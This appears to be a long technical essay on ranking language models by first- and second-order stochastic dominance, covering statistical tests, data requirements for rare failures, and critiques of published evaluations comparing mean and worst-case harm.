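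They also replace the squared shortfall with a smooth cost, log(1 + e^(βz)), where z is the shortfall on one metric, and add up the costs over the metrics. Unlike strict dominance, this cost depends on the units of each metric. With β at 0.2, the value in their experiment, the cost for a metric that runs from 0 to 1 stays between about 0.60 and 0.80 and is almost linear in z. For a metric that runs from 0 to 100, the cost can rise to about 20. The choice of units therefore weights the metrics unless they share a common scale. If they all run from 0 to 1, the total cost depends mostly on their averages, which would lose much of the information about dependence between metrics that the method is meant to capture.

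Rioux and colleagues ranked 12 language models on nine automatic metrics, using up to 5,000 instructions. They awarded points for each pairwise result and sorted the models by their totals, which gives every model a place even if some pairs are incomparable. Their method agreed more closely with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers than did two alternatives that first combine the metrics into one number. They hypothesize that it did better because it captures dependence between the metrics. But the alternative that ignores dependence did only slightly worse, so dependence may not have mattered much for these models. Agreement with ChatGPT is also weak evidence that cautious evaluators would accept the ranking.

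### Finding the most typical partial order

All these methods combine results across tasks before ranking the models. One can also rank the models separately on each task and then look for the most typical ranking. On a single prompt, one model ranks above another if it is no worse on any metric, so each prompt produces a partial order. A depth function measures how central each possible partial order is among those observed, and the most central one is similar to the median of a set of numbers.

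In a 2024 paper, Garces Arias and colleagues scored text from six language models, each run with 59 decoding settings, for coherence, diversity and predictability. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties ranked four settings of the same model, Mistral 7B, first to fourth. When they applied the depth function to those four over 1,314 prompts, the most central partial order left all four unranked, with a depth of 0.977 out of a maximum of 1. The Bradley–Terry order of the four therefore had little support from individual prompts.

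This result was partly to be expected, because the top four of 354 settings are likely to be close and the three metrics often rank settings differently. Very few of the pairwise comparisons showed a clear winner. Garces Arias and colleagues examined only four settings because the computation can double with each additional observation in the worst case.

A typical order can also miss rare failures. If one model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred and otherwise matches another, the most central partial order will show no difference between them, because the depth function treats that prompt as an outlier. A cautious evaluator would care about that prompt most.

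## How much data does it take to show dominance?

The four-model example gives every score exactly, but real evaluators test only a sample of tasks and have to infer the rest of the distribution. A few unseen failures can break dominance without noticeably changing the mean. Showing that one model dominates another therefore takes more data than showing that its mean is higher, and how much more depends mainly on how rare the worst scores are.

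### What counts as an observation

Scores can vary because tasks differ, because a model answers the same task differently on different runs, or because its developers started training from a different random state, called a seed. Testing two trained models on a sample of tasks supports a claim about how they would do on similar tasks. Repeating runs shows how reliable a model is on a given task, if the evaluator keeps the runs separate. If D scored 0 on half its runs of Task 1 and 40 on the other half, the average of 20 would hide the zeros. Repeated runs reveal little about how a model would do on a new question, so ten runs on each of 100 questions are no substitute for one run on each of 1,000.

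Repeating training with different random seeds provides evidence about the training method. When Arza and colleagues repeatedly trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, its error rate ranged from about 2.2% to 4%. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, introduced the almost stochastic order test to language processing because of this kind of variation. People deploying a language model usually have only one trained version available, so they need to know how its answers vary, not how another training run might have turned out.

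Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, showed how much the source of variation can matter. He gave three language models general-knowledge questions and varied the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it and the settings for generating text:

| What varied | MPT 7B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 37% | 51% |
| Prompt wording | 51% | 40% | 57% |
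| Worked examples | 51% | 43% | 59% |
| Generation settings | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| All three | 30% | 33% | 40% |

MPT beats Mistral by 12 points under the default settings but trails by 3 when everything varies. A deployer who will keep the settings fixed should use the first row, while a deployer whose users will choose their own settings should use a row closer to the last.

### Two null hypotheses

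A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be too surprising were that hypothesis true. The traditional null hypothesis is that one model dominates the other. *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018) traces this approach to McFadden in 1989, and Barrett and Donald extended it in 2003. To test whether A dominates D, their method finds the largest amount by which A's cumulative curve rises above D's. *PySDTest* (2023), a guide to a software package, describes one way to judge that gap, which is to pool the two sets of scores, repeatedly draw two new samples from the pool and measure the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the resampled ones, the test rejects dominance.

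If the test doesn't reject, the data may simply be too few. Some researchers nevertheless treat this result as proof of dominance, which *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls "simply wrong". Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, therefore start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model does not dominate. Rejecting that leaves only dominance. The possible conclusions about A and D are:

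| Hypotheses that the data reject | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| "A does not dominate D" | A dominates D |
| "A dominates D" | Some evaluator prefers D |
| "A dominates D" and "D dominates A" | A and D are incomparable |
| None | Unresolved |

Failing to reject "A does not dominate D" therefore doesn't make the models incomparable. That conclusion requires evidence against dominance in both directions.

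The test is simplest when each answer is correct, declined or wrong. Suppose model X gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong, while Y gets 50% right and 14% wrong, and each has answered its own random sample of 300 questions. To show that X first-order dominates Y, the test must find both that X is right more often and that it is wrong less often. It divides each difference by its standard error and uses the smaller result. Because X has to pass both checks, no correction for multiple testing is needed. Here the results are 2.47 for correct answers and 1.51 for wrong ones. The smaller is below the 1.645 required at the 5% level, so the comparison is unresolved. With the same percentages on 500 questions each, the smaller result would be 1.95, and the test would conclude that X dominates Y.

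Evaluators usually give both models the same questions, which makes their scores correlated. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results* extends the method to correlated samples and to second-order dominance.

### Why the tails prevent a proof

With a continuous score, no sample is large enough to reject non-dominance over the whole range. If the lowest score in the two samples belongs to Y, then one of Y's N scores is that low and none of X's are. Davidson and Duclos show that X's lead at that point, divided by its standard error, is √(N/(N − 1)), which is 1.0005 for 1,000 scores. More data only bring this ratio closer to 1, because the lowest score is always a single observation.

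Moving up the range of scores can raise the figure. If Y has the three lowest scores, it is about 1.73, which passes the usual threshold, but that threshold is unreliable with so few observations. If both models were equally prone to very low scores, all three would belong to Y one time in eight. Y would need the five lowest scores to bring that chance below 5%. Davidson and Duclos found that bootstrap tests, which resample the data to estimate the role of chance, can be much more reliable than the standard approximation.

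Davidson and Duclos's remedy is to test dominance only over a restricted range. The evaluator can fix the range in advance or look for the lowest starting point at which the test still rejects non-dominance. The result might be that X dominates Y above a score of 35, which applies to evaluators who regard all scores below 35 as equally bad. Davidson and Duclos defend a similar assumption for poverty, where people below some minimum income may all count as destitute. The assumption is much harder to defend for a hospital if a score of 30 means an unhelpful answer and 5 means a fatal one.

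Coarse grades avoid the problem if enough answers fall in the lowest and highest grades. In the four-model example, B scores 50 on a fifth of tasks and A never scores that low. About 90 random tasks for each model would give roughly an 80% chance of showing that A first-order dominates B.

### What rare failures cost

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.3%. The upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to 0.47%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

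These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If the 1,000 trials are ten runs on each of 100 questions, and a model either always fails a given question or never does, the limit is about 3%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the limit for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

Comparing two failure rates takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 3,700 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that a model that fails on 0.5% of tasks is safer than one that fails on 1%. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 37,000 tasks per model.

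How much unseen failures could lower a model's mean score depends on the range of the scale. If scores run from 0 to 100, failures on 0.3% of tasks can lower the mean by at most 0.3 points. If the worst outcome scored −10,000, they could lower it by about 30 points.

### The almost stochastic order test

Almost dominance is easier to establish than strict dominance because it tolerates a small violation. Baíllo and colleagues explain that when two distributions satisfy strict dominance, an arbitrarily small change to them can generally break it, so data can't distinguish strict dominance from a tiny violation. Under almost dominance, a violation ratio well below the threshold leaves room for sampling error.

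The almost stochastic order test applies this idea to the squared violation ratio. As Ulmer and colleagues implement it, the test of whether X beats Y has six steps:

1. Sort each model's scores to obtain its quantile function.
2. Use the two functions to calculate the squared violation ratio against X, written ε̂.
3. Draw new samples of the same sizes, n and m, from each model's own scores, with replacement, and recalculate the ratio. Repeat this many times.
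4. Multiply the differences between the recalculated ratios and ε̂ by √(nm/(n + m)), and take their variance, σ̂².
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound, ε_min = ε̂ − √((n + m)/(nm))·σ̂·Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645, so the bound lies above the estimate.
6. Declare X better if ε_min is below a threshold τ. When comparing several pairs, first divide α by the number of comparisons, which is the Bonferroni correction.

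The two square-root factors cancel, so the bound is ε̂ plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the resampled ratios. For C over B, the squared ratio is 0.167. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the bound would be 0.249, and C would beat B at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2.

In the simulations behind their threshold of 0.2, Ulmer and colleagues measured how often the test declared a winner between identical normal distributions, and how often it missed a real difference of one-third of a standard deviation:

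| Scores per model | False winners, τ = 0.2 | False winners, τ = 0.5 | Missed differences, τ = 0.2 | Missed differences, τ = 0.5 | Missed by t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 21.6% | 87.0% | 65.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 20.4% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 19.0% | 84.0% | 48.6% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.0% | 84.8% | 44.4% | 73.2% |

A threshold of 0.5 produces far more than 5% false winners, even though α is 0.05. One likely reason is that the normal approximation breaks down for identical distributions, where the total squared gap is zero and the ratio is undefined. The stricter threshold controls false winners but has little power. In these simulations, the better distribution is the other one shifted upwards, so it has strict first-order dominance. With 20 scores per model, the test fails to detect this about 85% of the time. A t-test, which compares only means,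 does somewhat better here but would still need about 110 scores per model to detect a difference of this size 80% of the time.

### How researchers misread the result

The bound ε_min is an upper limit on a violation ratio. Like a p-value, it lies between 0 and 1 and smaller is better, but an ε_min of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance of anything. A model that scores only a tenth of a point higher at every rank has a ratio of zero, so the bound doesn't measure the size of the lead, although Ulmer and colleagues write that the gap in performance grows as the value shrinks. A high bound doesn't show that two models are equally good, since small samples also produce high bounds.

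The demonstration in Ulmer and colleagues' own paper shows how easily a conclusion can go beyond the output. They compare settings for a program that learns to balance a pole, and conclude that updating part of the program every 10 steps worked best. A test of two settings supports this, giving 0.02 in favour of 10 steps over 20. But the table for three settings shows 1.0 in both directions for the same pair, which is no evidence for either.

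The choice of input can also change what the test shows. In one of Ulmer's comparisons, he resampled each language model's answers, calculated an accuracy for each resample and ran the test on those accuracies. The test found OLMo's 51% to 49% lead over MPT significant. But each accuracy is an average over a whole test set, so the spread of these accuracies reflects uncertainty about the mean, not variation between answers. An evaluator can also generate any number of them without asking the models another question. The test then shows at most that one model has a higher mean, which gives no information about rare failures.

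The tests that Baíllo and colleagues built on the area ratio are a better choice for a claim about risk attitudes. In these tests, almost dominance is the alternative hypothesis, so rejecting the null hypothesis supports it. The tests can also produce a confidence interval for the ratio. If the upper limit is 0.20, the evaluator can say that X is at least as good for everyone whose marginal value varies by a factor of 4 or less.

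### Adding tasks until the answer is clear

Evaluators often look at the results and then decide whether to run more tasks. Conventional tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so repeated checking makes a false winner more likely. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that stay valid however often the evaluator checks.

Their method tests the null hypothesis that A dominates D through a series of bets against it. A bettor starts with $1, picks a score z and stakes part of the money on each task. The bettor wins the stake if A scores z or less and D scores more, loses it if the reverse happens, and otherwise keeps it. If A really dominates D, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The test therefore rejects dominance at the 5% level if the bettor reaches $20.

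In the running example, a bettor who picks z = 80 wins on Tasks 3, 4 and 5 and never loses. Staking everything doubles the money with each win, so five wins are enough, which takes about eight random tasks on average. To refute "D dominates A", the bettor can pick z = 50 and win only on Task 1, so five wins take about 25 tasks. If Task 1 came up once in 1,000 tasks, they would take about 5,000. A real bettor doesn't know the best score to pick, so Arnold and colleagues spread the bets over many scores and shift money towards the scores whose bets have been winning. In one simulation, this method needed about 117 observations on average to reject dominance, compared with 126 for the fastest conventional test.

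Proving dominance remains harder. Arnold and colleagues show that no single test of this kind can work in every case where dominance holds. Their solution requires a restricted range and a minimum gap between the curves, and they leave the problem of almost dominance open.

### Failures that nobody records

Larger samples don't help if the missing outcomes differ from the recorded ones. A hospital may never learn what happened to patients who later went elsewhere, and a company may hear about a wrong answer only if a customer complains. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose only a quarter of yes-or-no outcomes are recorded, and half of those are yes. One predictor always answers no and another always answers yes, so each is wrong on half the recorded cases. If every missing outcome is no, the first is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If every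 missing outcome is yes, the figures are reversed. Collecting more records in the same way would never show which predictor is better.

Mansouri therefore asks the evaluator to set a limit, Γ, on how much the odds of a positive outcome may differ between hidden and recorded cases with the same known characteristics. If half of the recorded cases are positive and Γ is 2, between one-third and two-thirds of the matching hidden cases may be positive. He then calculates the lowest and highest tail averages compatible with that limit. In simulations with losses scaled from 0 to 1, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of this range from 0.614 to 0.147. Of that 0.147, 0.095 came from the hidden outcomes and would remain however large the sample.

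To see how often missing outcomes lead to wrong rankings, Mansouri took loans with known repayments and hid about 55% of the outcomes. When he assumed that hidden cases resembled recorded ones, he could rank all 120 pairs of predictors, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. When he allowed for the true difference between hidden and recorded cases, he ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly for the worst 5% of losses and left 23 unresolved. Leaving those pairs unresolved is reasonable if it avoids errors, but he knew the right Γ (how much difference to allow) because he had chosen which outcomes to hide. A deployer would have to justify Γ from outside evidence.

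Recovering some of the missing outcomes can help more than collecting new records. In the same loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when Mansouri chose the cases most likely to affect the tail, and 16% when he chose at random. His bounds cover tail averages for two-valued outcomes, not dominance in general. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) addresses dominance directly for surveys with missing answers, and also uses non-dominance as its null hypothesis.

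### Comparing many models

Comparing m models takes m(m − 1) tests, because each pair must be tested in both directions. Four models require 12 tests, 12 models require 132 and 50 models require 2,450. At the 5% level, 2,450 tests could produce as many as 122 false claims on average. Using several datasets or metrics multiplies the number of tests, and Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) warn in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that comparisons over many datasets can lead to erroneous conclusions.

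The Bonferroni correction for 50 models raises the required lead from 1.645 to about 4.1 standard errors. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference then takes about four times as much data. The correction also raises the upper limits on failure rates. If all 50 models complete 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on each model's failure rate is about 0.7% instead of 0.3%, because the limits must hold for all the models at once.

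Even after correction, the verdicts may not form a consistent order. Suppose three models fail on 10%, 12% and 14% of tasks, and the standard error of each difference is 1.5 points. The first and second are unresolved, as are the second and third, but the first is significantly better than the third. "Unresolved" therefore can't be treated as a tie, because the first and third would then have to be tied too. If each pair of models answers different tasks, the verdicts can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The almost stochastic order test can produce a circle even with complete data, because the squared ratio can rank models that way.

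The test that keeps the smallest lead avoids circular rankings if every comparison uses the same scores for each model and the same critical value. If X passes against Y and Y against Z, then X also passes against Z, because the leads add up while the standard error of their sum is no larger than the sum of their standard errors. Another way to avoid circular rankings is to draw a confidence band around each model's cumulative curve and rank X above Y only if X's band lies entirely below Y's over the chosen range. This always gives a consistent partial order, but it needs more data. In one of Arnold and colleagues' simulations, tests based on bands needed between 390 and 3,800 observations to reject dominance, while the betting test needed 110.

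## What happened when language models were ranked by dominance?

In 2024, Nitsure and colleagues at IBM made the first large attempt to rank language models by dominance. They used eight automatic metrics to score 12 open models' answers to 5,000 instructions against the expected answers. Newer models have since overtaken all 12.

The researchers wanted a single aggregate measure because they thought it critical for interpreting and communicating the results. To get one, they merged the metrics into one score per answer, then combined the comparisons between pairs of models into one ranking. Both steps affect how much a bad answer counts.

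### Merging eight metrics into one score

Nitsure and colleagues call the merged score a metrics portfolio, by analogy with an investor's mix of assets. They first replace an answer's score on each metric with its percentile, the share of all models' answers that score no higher. They then take a weighted geometric mean:

R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F₈^λ₈,

where F₁ to F₈ are the answer's percentiles, written from 0 to 1, and the weights λ₁ to λ₈ add up to 1. Each model ends up with 5,000 values of R, whose distribution can be compared with any other model's.

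Percentiles put all the metrics on a common scale, and the geometric mean penalizes answers that do well on some metrics but poorly on others. With two equally weighted metrics, percentiles of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.1.

However, percentiles discard information about how bad an answer is. Twelve models and 5,000 instructions produce 60,000 answers, and the worst 600 on a metric all get percentiles of about 0.01 or less, whether they are poor or disastrous. The running example shows what this can do. If the 0-to-100 score is the only metric, pooling the 20 scores of models A to D gives these percentiles for A and D, sorted from worst to best:

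| Model | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On the original scale, D trails A by 40 points at the bottom and leads by a total of 60 elsewhere. In percentiles, it trails by 0.25 and leads by 1.05. Nitsure and colleagues' second-order violation ratio puts A close to dominating D on the original scores (0.056), but D close to dominating A on the percentiles (0.062). Second-order dominance always depends on the scale, and on the percentiles a method meant to reward caution favours D, even though D gave the worst of all 20 answers.

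Nitsure and colleagues also tried a portfolio that accounts for dependence between metrics by measuring how often an answer beats others on every metric at once. It matched ChatGPT's grading somewhat better, but took about 1.5 hours to compute, while the geometric mean took less than a second.

### From pairs to a full ranking

To avoid choosing a threshold for almost dominance, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios against all its rivals. The model with the lowest average, which they call the one-versus-all violation ratio, ranks first. They call this relative dominance. For the four example models, on their original scores, it gives:

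| Model | First-order average | Second-order average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Under strict second-order dominance, A beats B and C, and the other four pairs stay unranked. Relative dominance ranks all six pairs, giving a total order. It places D below A, although risk-neutral evaluators prefer D. It also places B above C, although their violation ratios against each other are both exactly 0.50. B ranks higher only because it does better against D, and if we remove D, B and C tie. The order of two models can therefore depend on a third, as it can with the mean win rate.

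Nitsure and colleagues then test whether the difference between each pair of averages is larger than chance would explain, using 1,000 resamples and a correction for the number of pairs. A Borda count ranks the models by how many of these tests they win. When a difference could be due to chance, neither model gets a win, and the final list doesn't show which pairs were left unresolved.

The printed algorithm may also leave too few pairs unresolved. It divides the standard deviation of the resampled differences by the square root of the sample size, even though that standard deviation already shrinks as the sample grows. With 5,000 instructions, the lead required for a win would be about 70 times too small. If the program follows the printed formula, the tests would produce a winner in nearly every pair.

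### Why Flan-T5 fell from 6th to 12th

The most striking result concerned Flan-T5, a Google model:

| Ranking method | Flan-T5 | StableLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate on the portfolio | 6th | 8th |
| Relative first-order dominance on the portfolio | 11th | 10th |
| Relative second-order dominance on the portfolio | 12th | 11th |
| Relative second-order dominance on ChatGPT's grades | 11th | 12th |

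Nitsure and colleagues conclude that the mean win rate overrates models with severe failures. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of caution, because a win rate also ignores how much a model wins or loses by. Suppose one model scores 51 on six tasks and 0 on four, and its rival scores 50 on all ten. The first wins 60% of the tasks, but its mean is only 30.6, so even a risk-neutral evaluator should prefer the rival. Isolating the effect of caution would require comparing the second-order ranking with a ranking by the portfolio's mean.

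The first-order result also suggests that caution wasn't the main reason for Flan-T5's drop. First-order dominance doesn't assume that evaluators are cautious, yet Flan-T5 had already fallen to 11th under that ranking, and it fell only one more place, to 12th, under the second-order ranking. The first- and second-order rankings order 4 of the 66 pairs of models differently, while the mean win rate and second-order rankings order 13 differently.

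Caution affected the ranking more in a second analysis, in which Nitsure and colleagues ranked the models on each metric separately and then combined the eight rankings. Flan-T5 came 5th by mean win rate, 8th by first-order dominance and 12th by second-order dominance. Its worst answers probably lowered its rank, but how much depends on how the metrics are combined.

Nitsure and colleagues treat ChatGPT's grades as a proxy for human evaluation. The mean win rate reverses 16 pairs of models relative to the second-order ranking of those grades, while the second-order portfolio ranking reverses 9. The first-order portfolio ranking also reverses 9, so the better agreement isn't specific to second-order dominance. The better agreement also depends heavily on two models, Flan-T5 and StableLM. Without them, the mean win rate reverses 7 of the remaining 45 pairs and the second-order portfolio ranking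 reverses 8.

The grades are a poor measure of severe failure. ChatGPT compared two answers at a time and judged either that one was better or that both were equally good or equally bad. The scoring formula subtracts one model's points from the other's, so "both good" and "both bad" each contribute zero. A model's score on an instruction is therefore twice its wins minus its losses, and a model that gives a dangerous answer loses no points if its rivals' answers are equally dangerous.

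Avoiding a threshold made little difference to this ranking. Nitsure and colleagues also ranked the models with fixed second-order thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. Two of these gave the same order as relative dominance, and the third swapped only the models in 7th and 8th place.

### Toxic text from five models

For their second application, Nitsure and colleagues had five models each complete about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, ten times per prompt. The models were Llama 2 in three sizes, MPT 30B and Falcon 40B. Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, rated the completions on six measures, including insults, threats and profanity. The service scored each completion both by itself and together with its prompt.

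Three sets of prompts (toxic, harmless and both combined), each scored in two ways, gave six comparisons. The first- and second-order portfolio rankings were identical in five of them, and in the sixth, Llama 2 7B and 13B swapped places. Combining separate rankings for each measure instead produced one larger disagreement, on harmless prompts scored together with their completions, where MPT came first by first-order dominance and fourth by second-order dominance.

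The decision to include the prompt in the score had a much larger effect. These are the second-order portfolio rankings on toxic prompts:

| Text scored | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | MPT 30B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 40B |
| Prompt and completion | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |

Six of the ten pairs reverse order. Evaluators who disagreed about which model was least toxic would have learned more by deciding what to score than by debating how risk-averse they were.

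### Average harm and the worst 5%

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared average harm directly with harm in the worst cases. They tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) as judges. The first two judges were also among the models tested.

The judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, with each rating scaled from 0 to 1. Abhishek and colleagues combined the three judges' ratings with a formula that gives extra weight to the harshest. Ratings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, for example, become 0.5 instead of their mean of 0.3. They then combined the four kinds of harm as if they were independent probabilities:

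H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k),

where b, f, e and k are the four ratings. Finally, they converted H into log-risk, L = −log(1 − H), apart from a tiny constant that keeps L finite. Ratings of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give H = 0.55 and L = 0.79. Abhishek and colleagues stress that H is a score and not a calibrated probability of real harm.

The table gives each model's mean log-risk and its averages over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. Lower is better throughout.

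| Model | Mean log-risk | Log-risk, worst 5% | H, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
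| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide large differences in worst-case harm, but their own table gives little support for this. Ranking by the tail average of log-risk instead of the mean reverses only one of the 55 pairs of models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap widely on both measures, so chance may explain the reversal. Their example of a "decision flip" compares gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek-Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

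Abhishek and colleagues also describe the means as covering a comparatively narrow range. That is true in absolute terms, since the means span 2.0 units and the tail averages span 6.7. But the means vary more in relative terms. The largest mean is about 13.6 times the smallest, while the largest tail average is only 5.0 times the smallest. They also write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. But in every pair with a twofold difference in the tail, one model's mean is at least 2.8 times the other's.

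The two orders agree so closely partly because the worst prompts contribute much of the mean. The worst 5% of prompts account for between 19% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 54% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of a model's total log-risk, calculated by multiplying its tail average by 0.05 and dividing by its mean. A model with a bad tail will therefore almost always have a worse mean too.

How harm is measured changes the order at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tail average is lower than Qwen3-235B's in log-risk but higher in H, because log-risk gives extra weight to cases where H is close to 1. For example, two answers with H = 0.95 and 0.985 have a lower average H than two answers at 0.97, but a higher average log-risk (3.60 against 3.51). Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reverses three pairs in the tail ranking. Replacing the combined log-risk with the worst of the four kinds of harm reverses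 four pairs.

### Setting a limit on the tail

Abhishek and colleagues recommend using the tail average to exclude models rather than to rank them. An evaluator sets a limit τ, and the admissible set contains every model whose average log-risk over the worst 5% is no higher than τ. With τ = 4, the first five models in the table qualify. If the evaluator also requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 4, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro remain.

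This is a clear rule for a deployer who can justify a limit, but a limit of 4 is hard to interpret because log-risk has no natural unit. A model might also pass by refusing to answer, since Abhishek and colleagues measured harm but not usefulness.

The admissible set differs from the undominated set. In the running example, a deployer who requires an average of at least 40 on the worst fifth of tasks would admit A, B and C and exclude D, while the undominated set under second-order dominance is A and D. This requirement keeps B and C, which no cautious evaluator should choose over A, and removes D, which a risk-neutral evaluator would choose.

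Abhishek and colleagues describe their results as a partial order because they can statistically separate only 44 of the 55 pairs of models. In the terms used here, the other 11 pairs are unresolved rather than incomparable, because a tail average at a single level puts all models in order once there are enough data.

### How often mean and tail orders conflict

The mean and the tail average sometimes have to rank models the same way. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that when imperfect outcomes make up a smaller share of results than the chosen tail, the tail average moves exactly with the mean. Suppose one model loses 10 points on 2% of tasks and another loses 20 points on 1%, and both otherwise score 100. Both have a mean of 99.8 and average 96 over the worst 5%. They differ only over a smaller tail, such as the worst 1%, where they average 90 and 80.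 For reliable models, the average over the worst 5% may therefore give an evaluator no information beyond the mean.

Results from medicine show more conflict. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected ratings of language models' answers from at least 736 clinicians. The ratings run from −2 to +2, and −1 or below marks a clinically meaningful failure. Llama 3.3 70B-Meditron and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same mean for harmlessness, 0.93 and 0.92, but 14.8% of Meditron's ratings are failures compared with 7.2% of Gemini's. A share of failures isn't a tail average, because it ignores how severe each failure is, but it raises the same question:

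| What evaluators measured | Orders compared | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Social harm, 11 models | Mean and worst 5% | 1 of 55 |
| Harmlessness in medicine, 12 models | Mean and share of failures | 8 of 66 |
| Accuracy in medicine, 12 models | Mean and share of failures | 1 of 66 |

In three of the eight reversals for harmlessness, the failure rates differ by 0.3 percentage points or less. Elhassan and colleagues also warn that the models were not all tested on the same cases, so some differences may come from the cases rather than the models.

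*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models with a hospital ward and found that average safety scores and severe-risk rates broadly agreed. Every model had a better average safety score than the ward, and the top six had severe-risk rates of at most 11%, half the ward's rate. With recalibrated scores and a threshold of 2.5, every severe-risk rate fell below 3%, including the ward's, so the apparent danger depends heavily on the threshold evaluators choose.

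The clearest reversal between strong models comes from Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They tested eight models as agents that had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Each model made 50 runs, scored from 0 to 1 by how well its records matched the correct ones:

| Model | Mean | Average of worst fifth | Worst run | Runs reaching 0.9 |
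|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |

Neither model dominates the other in this sample, because GPT-5 has the higher mean and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the higher worst score. An evaluator should prefer Haiku if they give each point in the worst fifth of runs more than about 1.4 times the weight of other points.

A single run accounts for this reversal. GPT-5 scored below 0.9 in 14 runs, including its ten worst. Only one of those ten can have scored zero, because if two had, the other eight would have had to average 0.9. The remaining nine average 0.80, about the same as Haiku's ten worst, so without that one failure GPT-5 would have at least matched Haiku in the tail as well. An evaluator choosing between them should run many more trials before relying on this difference.

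Zhang and colleagues also emphasize GPT-4o, which ranks fifth by mean and has a worst score of zero. The three models below it also have a worst score of zero, so this isn't a reversal. GPT-4o's failures do have an identifiable cause. In a further 30 runs of one task, it succeeded in all 14 runs where it changed a mistaken page number and failed in all 16 where it didn't.

As with toxicity and social harm, the measurement method mattered more than the choice between mean and tail. The benchmark originally used fixed program code to handle retries and duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues reran seven of the models on one task with that code, all seven submitted identical results, so they tied on every summary.

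Ranking by mean and ranking by tail therefore conflict for a small share of all pairs, but that share understates how often a deployer will face a conflict. In most pairs, one model is much better overall, whereas a deployer usually has to choose between models with similar averages. The two rankings conflict for six of the 17 pairs whose mean harmlessness ratings differ by less than 0.1, and for one of the six pairs in the social-harm data whose means are within 10% of each other.

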